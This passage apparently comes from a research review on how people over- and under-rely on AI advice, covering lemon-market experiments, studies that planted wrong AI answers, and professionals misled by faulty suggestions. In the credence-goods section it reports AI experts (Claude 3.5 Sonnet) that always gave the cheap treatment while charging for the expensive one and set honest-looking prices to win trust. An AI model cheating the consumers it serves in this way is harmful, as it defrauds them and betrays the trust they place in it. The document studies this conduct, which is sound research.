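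Erlei and colleagues tested how people behave in a market for lemons, with 330 online participants and simulated AI systems. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and a correct answer earned 30 coins either way. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The ten systems changed after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

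Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. For each number of lemons, 50 participants saw only the systems' names and another 50 could also see an accuracy label. All the good systems had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the lemons, which represented systems that do well on tests but badly in real use. The remaining 30 participants faced nine lemons but could also see the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the one good system.

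The case with six lemons shows what a label is worth. Without one, the chance of picking a good system is 0.40. Among systems with a high label, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

(0.40 × 1) ÷ (0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × ⅓) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67.

Counting the systems gives the same answer, since all four good systems and two of the lemons have high labels. A good system earns an average of 27 coins per decision, and a lemon earns 4.5. Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people deciding on their own would be right 55% of the time, which earns an average of 16.5 coins.

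| | Chance that the system is good | Expected coins from delegating | Gain over deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.40 | 13.5 | −3 |
| High accuracy label | 0.67 | 19.5 | +3 |

To earn as much as possible, participants should therefore have always delegated when there were labels and never when there were none. But labels made no significant difference to how often people delegated, regardless of the number of lemons.

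Participants responded to the number of lemons, but too weakly. The paper's counts, combined across the groups with and without labels, show that participants delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% with six, and 33% with nine. They used AI too little with three lemons, when delegating paid on average, and too much with nine, when it lost money on average.

People made the same error in their beliefs, overestimating the number of lemons when there were few and underestimating it when there were many. Their estimates did not improve significantly, even though people learned after every decision whether the answer was right. This pattern makes it hard to blame the overuse on a special faith in AI, because someone with no idea how many of the ten systems were lemons might guess about five, and would then be too suspicious when there were few lemons and too trusting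 when there were many.

Labels helped people choose better systems. With three lemons, the groups with labels earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than the groups without them, and with six lemons they earned 24 more, which is roughly one extra correct answer in ten. With nine lemons the gain was only 8 coins, which could be due to chance. Some of the remaining mistakes resemble automation bias. Participants could see a label by moving the mouse over a system, yet with six lemons they picked lemons more often than someone who always chose a high label would have. The paper is inconsistent on whether people with labels knew the share of lemons. They would have needed it for the full calculation, but not to avoid a system with a low label.

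The participants with full information made the opposite mistake and delegated too little. They could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. That loss implies they got only about half of the decisions they made themselves right. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or lingering distrust of AI, but did not test these explanations. They also mention risk aversion, which seems wrong because the answer with a 90% chance of being right was both safer and more profitable.

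Information asymmetry was no longer a problem for these 30 people, but algorithm aversion became one. If people in general underuse systems they know to be good, better information might correct some overreliance without leading them to use AI well.

This experiment is a better test of Akerlof's theory than of credence goods, because participants saw the result of every decision and errors could not stay hidden. The researchers also asked participants six times how many of the systems were lemons, which would make most people wary. Outside the laboratory, users often get neither the results nor such a warning, so they may well be more trusting.

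A simulated market with fixed sellers also can't show whether bad systems drive out good ones, or what companies would choose to disclose. Participants had no way to check an AI answer before accepting it, so the experiment provides little evidence about why people skip checks. The lemons were also unrealistically bad. On a yes-or-no question, a system that is right 15% of the time does far worse than a coin toss. A real system that is wrong one time in five could be much harder to recognize as a lemon.

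### Human and AI experts with a reason to cheat

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments on credence goods. Four consumers could each approach one of four experts or stay out of the market. Each consumer had a big or a small problem with equal probability and earned 10 points, minus the price, if the expert solved it. Staying out earned 1.6 points. The expert knew which problem the consumer had and chose between two treatments. The expensive one cost the expert 6 points and solved either problem, while the cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. Consumers saw the experts' prices before choosing an expert but then had to accept whatever treatment and charge followed.

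With no further rules, a selfish expert will always use the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The consumer then has a 50% chance of gaining 10 points, which gives an average payoff of 5 points minus the price. Prices are in whole points, so approaching such an expert is worthwhile only if the higher price is 3 or less.

Erlei first used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play both experts and consumers. When experts were not liable for solving the problem, no AI consumer approached one in any of the simulated markets. The consumers avoided even AI experts instructed to maximize both sides' combined earnings, most of whom would have treated them honestly. With no trade at all, this is an extreme form of Akerlof's result.

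Human consumers were much more trusting. Without rules, 66% approached a human expert, while between 44% and 50% approached an AI expert instructed to maximize its owner's earnings, depending on whether the AI also had records of earlier markets. The table gives the total earnings of each group of four. Consumers who all stayed out would have earned a total of 6.4 points.

| Type of expert, no rules | Consumers who approached | Four consumers' earnings | Four experts' earnings |
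|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| AI with instructions only | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| AI with records of AI markets | 50% | −0.8 | 10.0 |
| AI with records of human markets | 47% | −0.3 | 9.3 |

People trusted the AI experts less than the human ones, as the theory of hidden quality would suggest, but still too much. The AI experts always chose the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, which was 5 or 7 points, so consumers who approached one would, on average, have done better to stay out. Approaching a human expert turned out slightly better than staying out because most human experts were honest, although about 30% intended to cheat at least one consumer.

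The consumers couldn't see the treatment in advance, but they knew the prices and payoffs, so they could have worked out what a selfish expert would do. The same reasoning would have made them too pessimistic about the human experts. One plausible explanation is that some consumers assumed the AI would be honest, which is often a fair assumption about people but was unwarranted for this system.

A variant of the experiment, in which Erlei let experts charge only for the treatment they gave, supports this. If an expert's prices yield the same profit on both treatments, the expert has no financial reason to choose the wrong one, and human experts often set such prices. The AI system with records of human markets did so too, charging 4 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, for a profit of 2 either way. These prices looked honest because they resembled those of honest people,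 and about as many consumers approached the AI system as approached human experts (67% and 66%). But it still always used the cheap treatment, and its consumers earned 4.8 points per group, compared with 8.6 for those with human experts.

Making experts liable for solving the problem removed the difference in trust. About 78% of consumers then approached an expert, whether human or AI. But the AI systems could still overcharge, and two of the three versions left consumers with less than the human experts did (7.6 points per group against 10.1). The third version set lower prices and left consumers with more.

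These results come from one older model, and newer ones may set prices or treat customers differently. The consumers were also unusual, because around 60% of the people who began the surveys dropped out at the comprehension questions. Those who remained probably understood the experts' incentives better than most chatbot users understand a company's, which makes their willingness to approach the AI experts more striking. But choices made for a few points in a one-time game may not be a good guide to how people choose a source of medical or legal advice.

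In the final set of markets, human experts could choose whether to let the AI system act for them, and a large majority did. When the system's objective was to maximize the expert's earnings and there were no other rules, 56% of consumers approached an expert if they knew this objective and 70% if they did not. Hiding the objective lowered consumers' average earnings from 2.1 points to 1.2, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out, and raised experts' average earnings from 1.1 points to 1.9.

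When experts could choose the system's objective, disclosure increased trust instead. Consumers approached an expert 80% of the time if they could see the chosen objective and 66% if they could not, and they favored systems whose objective included consumers' earnings. They earned an average of 2.9 points with disclosure and 1.7 without. The disclosed objectives were always true in the experiment. Erlei notes that without regulation, every expert would have an incentive to advertise a generous objective, whatever the real one was, so consumers would have no reason to believe the claims.

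## Experiments that give ordinary users wrong AI answers

Participants in the market experiments knew that some of the AI systems were bad, or could work out that an expert had a reason to cheat. People who ask a chatbot a question at home usually get no such hint. Several recent experiments come closer to everyday use by giving people an ordinary-looking AI assistant and secretly making some or all of its answers wrong.

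People who check an AI's answers and people who accept them unchecked act the same way when the answers are right, so researchers have to plant errors to tell them apart. Researchers also need a comparison group without AI, because some people who follow a wrong answer would have made the same mistake on their own.

### Puzzles that people could solve themselves

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, suppose a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people will answer that the pen costs 20 cents. The correct answer is 10 cents, because if the pen cost 20 cents, the notebook would cost $2.20 and the two together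 $2.40.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Participants did not have to use the assistant or follow its suggestions.

People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, a loss of 14 points. They opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

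The 79.8% overstates how much the assistant changed people's answers, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces published results in which 455 people who did similar puzzles without help gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. By a rough calculation from Shaw and Nave's figures, every 100 consultations of a faulty assistant led to about 27 fewer correct answers, although people followed it about 80 times. This assumes that the assistant made no difference when people left it closed.

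Averaged over correct and faulty answers, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. Confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65.3% without the assistant to 77.0% with it. People working alone overrated themselves by about 20 percentage points, and people with the assistant by about 26. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the assistant was set to give wrong answers as when it was set to give right ones.

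Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender" and contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result. When people consulted a faulty assistant, they followed its wrong answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. In 19.7%, people overrode the answer and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave classed as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

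This classification depends only on the final answer. Someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who had already made the same mistake before opening the chat. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people rely too much on AI than that they don't think. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

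### Time pressure, rewards and personality

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut the accuracy of people working alone from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not make people rely more on the assistant. They opened the chat for 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without the limit, and followed a similar share of its wrong answers (72.3% and 74.6%). This may be because asking a chatbot also takes time.

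In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. When they asked the AI for an answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither rewards nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the AI's correct answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of all its answers.

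Even with rewards and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers, and the harm from a faulty assistant did not clearly shrink. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% without AI, but only from 30.7% to 45.5% with a faulty assistant. The faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points without rewards and feedback and by 19 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

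Shaw and Nave varied rewards and feedback together, so either could have produced the improvement. Rewards should help if people were saving effort, because they give people a reason to think harder, while feedback should help if people didn't know how often the assistant is wrong.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average as for someone with average trust. This fits the overtrust account, but participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the assistant may have influenced their answers.

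Need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, had a weaker effect. In the first experiment, people who scored high on it opened the chat less often and did better when the assistant was faulty. Among those who opened the chat, high scorers were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer, although they had some advantage in the combined data from all three experiments.

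Anyone who can add could check an answer to the notebook puzzle in seconds, so evidence against a wrong answer was available to many participants, though perhaps not to all. Even with rewards and feedback, people working alone got more than a third of the puzzles wrong. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) cites several studies which argue that scores on such puzzles largely reflect numerical or other cognitive ability. People who struggle with the arithmetic may find a wrong answer with a fluent explanation as hard to fault as a wrong answer about medicines.

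### Film details that few people remember

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that people could not answer by reasoning alone. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants never learned which model it was.

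In Study 1b, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%.

An accuracy of 10% is about what people would get by copying the AI. For each question, Marcoccia and colleagues showed one of three recorded answers, chosen at random. Under their marking rules, two of the 18 recorded answers (a white uniform and a green turtle) are acceptable, so someone who copied every time would get about 11% right.

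Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't follow, because whether it is sensible to rely on an adviser depends on what a person can know about it beforehand, and these participants couldn't find out that they had been given a weak model. The researchers put the questions to three stronger models in July 2026. By their marking rules, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about half. With one of the better models, confidence of 76 would have been about right.

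Declining to answer also had no advantage without payment, since a wrong answer carried no penalty. In other groups, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong.

In Study 2, payment raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17% and reduced the average number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. But they still declined only 2% of the questions. On these figures, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without it lost about 1 cent. Study 3 reminded participants of the payments before every question, and there payment had a clearer effect on how often they declined, raising the rate from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it.

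Study 4 showed the advice automatically, as some search engines now do. Without payment, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw advice and 35% when they didn't. Among people who saw advice, payment raised the share of questions declined to 7% and accuracy from 7% to 14%. People without AI got 27% right with or without payment. Payment seems to have helped by making people ignore bad advice, since it could not make them remember more about the films.

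In Study 2, people without AI or payment answered 28% of the questions correctly, from memory or by guessing, so the AI replaced a correct answer on roughly 18 questions in 100. Some of those cases may be automation bias, if people half remembered the right answer and abandoned it. On most of the other questions, people probably had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

### Comparing the puzzles with the films

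The table compares the first puzzle experiment with the unpaid groups in Study 2 of the film experiments. The confidence figure for puzzles done with AI covers both correct and faulty answers, because participants gave only one overall rating.

| | Puzzles | Film details |
|---|---|---|
| How people could check an answer | By doing the arithmetic | Mainly from memory |
| How often people consulted a faulty AI | 53% | 91% |
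| Correct without AI | 45.8% | 27.6% |
| Correct with a faulty AI | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| Confidence without AI | 65.3 | 29.6 |
| Confidence with AI | 77.0 | 75.9 |

People consulted the AI much more often about films than about puzzles, which makes sense if they turn to it when they have no other way to find an answer. With AI, people were almost equally confident in both experiments, even though people working alone felt far less sure about the films. Confidence with AI may have depended more on what people thought of the assistant than on their own knowledge. But the comparison is loose because the experiments had different participants and measured confidence differently.

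Automation bias plausibly explains many of the puzzle errors, since people could have caught them with a little arithmetic. It explains fewer of the film errors, which hidden quality explains better. But neither set of experiments varied only what people knew about the AI's quality, so neither tests information asymmetry directly.

### Telling people how good the AI is

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Participants picked the contestant they believed, saw an AI's pick, and could then switch. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the group, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only some participants learned how accurate the AI was.

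Participants who didn't know the worst AI's accuracy did significantly worse with it than they had alone. Disclosing its accuracy prevented the drop. The best AI improved results whether or not participants knew how good it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people relied too much on the weaker AIs because they overestimated how good those AIs were. This matches the economic argument that hidden quality produces too much trust only when buyers are also too optimistic. However, the worst AI was extremely poor, and few real products come with an accuracy figure for the user's exact task.

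In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether people can tell for themselves how good an assistant is. Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, before answering again. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

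When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and participants did not become wary of a chatbot after four conversations in which it defended only falsehoods.

The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about the same as tossing a coin, so for most people the chatbot's advice was in effect a credence good. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, so they did not need a run of correct answers before relying on a chatbot.

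These results help interpret the puzzle experiment that combined rewards and feedback. Payment alone had a modest effect in the film experiments, while here feedback alone made a large difference to whom people trusted. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that lack of information was a substantial part of the problem.

### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

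Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that labelling advice as "AI" made a difference in the cooperation game where AI advice swayed people who had already judged the other player unreliable. This suggests that people don't simply follow whatever advice they get. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), an earlier outline of the design, explains the payoffs. One player could keep a sum of money or hand it over. If the player handed it over, the money tripled, and the other player either returned half of it or kept everything. Handing over the money therefore paid on average only if the other player would return half of it more than two-thirds of the time.

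Participants received the advice only once, so they had no experience to suggest that it was better than their own judgment. Following advice that contradicted the other player's record is close to strong automation bias, although nobody could be certain in advance that the advice was wrong. Klingbeil and colleagues also found that overreliance often had undesired effects on third parties.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found no overall effect of labelling guidance as coming from an AI rather than from humans. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half synthetic, with guidance that was wrong half the time. On average, participants agreed with the "AI" guidance on 48.4 faces and the "human" guidance on 46.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

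Participants agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. In earlier research, people classified these kinds of faces correctly about 67% of the time without guidance. Someone who ignored the guidance completely would therefore agree with it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of the 40 where it was wrong. The guidance had little influence, since it added only about four agreements in each case, and people were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. These figures don't support Pearson and colleagues' conclusion that people used the guidance strategically.

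The influence may have been small partly because participants could see the faces themselves, and the researchers had chosen faces that most people could classify. Among participants with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Pearson and colleagues did not find this among participants with human guidance.

In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well. Shaw has said that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The way a chatbot talks could matter as much as its label.

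For *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) recruited 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person asked the assistant one question and received false information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less likely to see a conversational assistant as a mere machine, incapable of judgment.

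They also varied whether people could verify the information. Some participants had no way to check it, some saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check, and some had to click it before continuing. Clicking the button reduced trust, but the icon alone did not. When the check was optional, nearly half the participants used it.

The others did not open evidence that was one click away. Those who believed the claim clearly showed weak automation bias, but some may have skipped the check because they had already dismissed the claim as absurd. The experiment also measured what people thought of the information, not whether they would have acted on it. Far fewer people might give up chemotherapy for ginger than would rate the claim as credible.

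### Would people behave this way in everyday use?

Participants in the puzzle experiments had good reason to expect a competent assistant. In published results on similar puzzles, ChatGPT-4 got 96% right and people got 38%. Someone who knew this would usually be wise to copy the chatbot, and would have no reason to suspect that the researchers had tampered with it.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 cents and a check catches 80% of errors. Under the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, a check is worth about 0.6 cents if the assistant is wrong 4% of the time and 8 cents if it is wrong half the time. Someone might well spend a few seconds checking for 8 cents but not for 0.6, and participants without feedback could not tell which situation they were in.

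This objection makes the users look more reasonable, but it doesn't make the wrong answers less harmful. It also applies poorly to the study by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants had specific evidence against the advice and had already formed a view.

Small stakes are another possible explanation. The payments of 10 or 20 cents reduced overreliance somewhat, and *When Thinking Pays Off*, a 2025 experiment with 180 people, also found that rewarding independent decisions reduced it. Larger rewards might reduce it further, and nobody in these experiments was risking their health or savings. But higher stakes can help only if people can tell good advice from bad. A patient with a serious illness has a strong reason to be careful but may still be unable to judge what a chatbot says about it.

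The harm from overreliance depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong, so these experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, not how much AI harms them overall. The AI was wrong about half the time in the puzzle and face experiments and almost always in the film experiments, far more often than a good chatbot is on most everyday questions. If people used the assistant the same way whatever its accuracy, the first puzzle experiment implies that it would improve their results as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone.

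Frequent mistakes could put participants on their guard, so the experiments may understate how readily people accept an occasional error. The volunteers who searched images for tools missed far more of them when tools were rare. But many participants didn't seem to notice even frequent mistakes. In the first puzzle experiment, confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose, and without feedback people did not become wary of a chatbot that was always wrong. The high error rates probably mattered most where people also got feedback.

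*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) raises the separate concern that a long series of decisions may make participants complacent. This could apply to someone judging 80 faces, but is less of a worry for someone answering six film questions or solving seven puzzles.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. If it did, most of the extra answers would be correct, so people would often be better off, but they would also have fewer chances to learn which questions the AI gets wrong.

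## Experiments with professionals: whether expertise protects

Most people had no way to correct an AI that got the color of a cartoon turtle wrong. A radiologist reading a mammogram is better able to catch an error, because the evidence is in the image and she has the training to interpret it. If professionals still follow wrong advice about their own work, a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. But these experiments don't remove information asymmetry entirely, because a radiologist may be able to judge a particular suggestion without knowing how often the system is wrong.

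### Teachers with the answers marked in front of them

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a task that needed almost no expertise. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were right. Either four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, or only one was, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

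When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.39 for those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points (22%), compared with 0.20 points (14%) in the raw averages. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

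This is close to a pure case of automation bias, because the evidence was on the screen and took seconds to count. But most of the error had little to do with AI. Leaving the harsh mark unchanged would have produced an error of 3 points, and even teachers correcting a colleague removed only slightly more than half of that error. Some may have been reluctant to overrule an existing mark. Others may have thought that a fair mark depends on more than the number of right answers. Several commented that they also consider illness, learning difficulties or a student's family circumstances, which may be why teachers corrected generous marks less fully than harsh ones, whoever had given them.

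It is unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's article *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence", but the study's evidence for this is inconsistent. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able than a human grader, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able in both situations. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying their choices.

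The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. It had little or no effect on the others, although the differences between these groups are uncertain. The effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, so general doubts about AI did not protect them much.

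### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Experience seems to help more when the task is difficult. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

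All the radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, and the least experienced did worst. However, nobody graded the same mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the drop could have come from the mammograms with wrong suggestions being harder to grade.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include that comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers in each study gave the right answer, which for the brain scans means rating a scan as unremarkable when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm.

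| Experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false alarm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false alarms did not change how many scans the very experienced readers rated as unremarkable. That is encouraging, but the study had only nine readers, about three at each level of experience. Even the very experienced mammogram readers got fewer than half the grades right when the suggestion was wrong.

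*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, suggests that experience can reduce the harm from wrong AI advice without reducing the benefit of correct advice. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points among all participants and by 13.0 among students. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points among all participants and by twice as much, 9.6 points, among students.

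### Correct judgments that the AI overturned

A stricter measure of harm counts only the cases in which a professional answered correctly without the AI and then switched to its wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues used this measure in a study of 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells that one type of DNA test requires.

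Of the 560 estimates that experts made with AI, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one. The 7% understates how often experts gave up a correct estimate when the AI was wrong, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert's estimate could easily shift from 27% to 23% over two weeks, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

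Experts made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. The countdown did not increase the number of overturned estimates, which was 19 in each condition, but it seems to have made them less accurate. They were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is tentative.

Across all the estimates, AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, even though it led them to the wrong side of the 25% line slightly more often than to the right side. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as anchoring, a bias in which a number someone has seen pulls their own estimate towards it. But averaging two estimates of similar quality is often a sensible way to reduce error.

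Medical students showed a similar mix of gains and losses in a pilot study by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year students ranked the possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who were least accurate at first gained the most, though they also had the most room to improve.

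Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy declined both rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, which they see as consistent with automation bias. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the students rated how much the chatbot had influenced them, and a chatbot can be influential whether it is right or wrong. The second-year students may also have lacked the knowledge to recognize a bad suggestion, in which case they were not ignoring evidence they could have used.

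### Professionals who give AI too little weight

Other experiments found the opposite problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Judged against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists had seen the AI's test results and 50 examples of its output, so they knew a good deal about it.

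Even so, the AI's predictions did not make the professionals more accurate on average. They did use the predictions, and the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and worsened when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly canceled out.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modeled how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own reading. The model uses odds, meaning the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

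log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

"AI evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. The weight a person gives this evidence is *b*, and the weight they give their own reading is *d*. Both equal 1 for someone who combines the evidence perfectly. In this framework, automation bias means giving the AI more weight than one's own reading (*b* > *d*), and automation neglect means giving it less (*b* < *d*). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading.

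Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a collapsed lung, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 8. The correct answer is then odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would say about 34%.

Neglect alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from the separate mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading, when both come from the same X-ray. If both are based on the same faint shadow, the AI's prediction adds no new evidence, but the radiologist counts the shadow twice. People can therefore underuse an AI overall and still be misled by it in particular cases.

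Doctors also seem to underuse chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so on these cases doctors would on average have done better by copying its answers.

One possible cause is overconfidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found overconfidence in a fact-checking experiment, although the fact-checkers were members of the public recruited online. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing a probability based on GPT-4o's answers. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of statements given a 70% probability were true, and explained this to participants. Participants earned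 more for accurate answers and saw the correct answer after every statement.

When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to copy it. They were overconfident, and 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that people gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave their own information too much. The estimates for radiologists differ, with a weight close to 1 on their own reading and far too little on the AI, so overconfidence may not explain their behavior.

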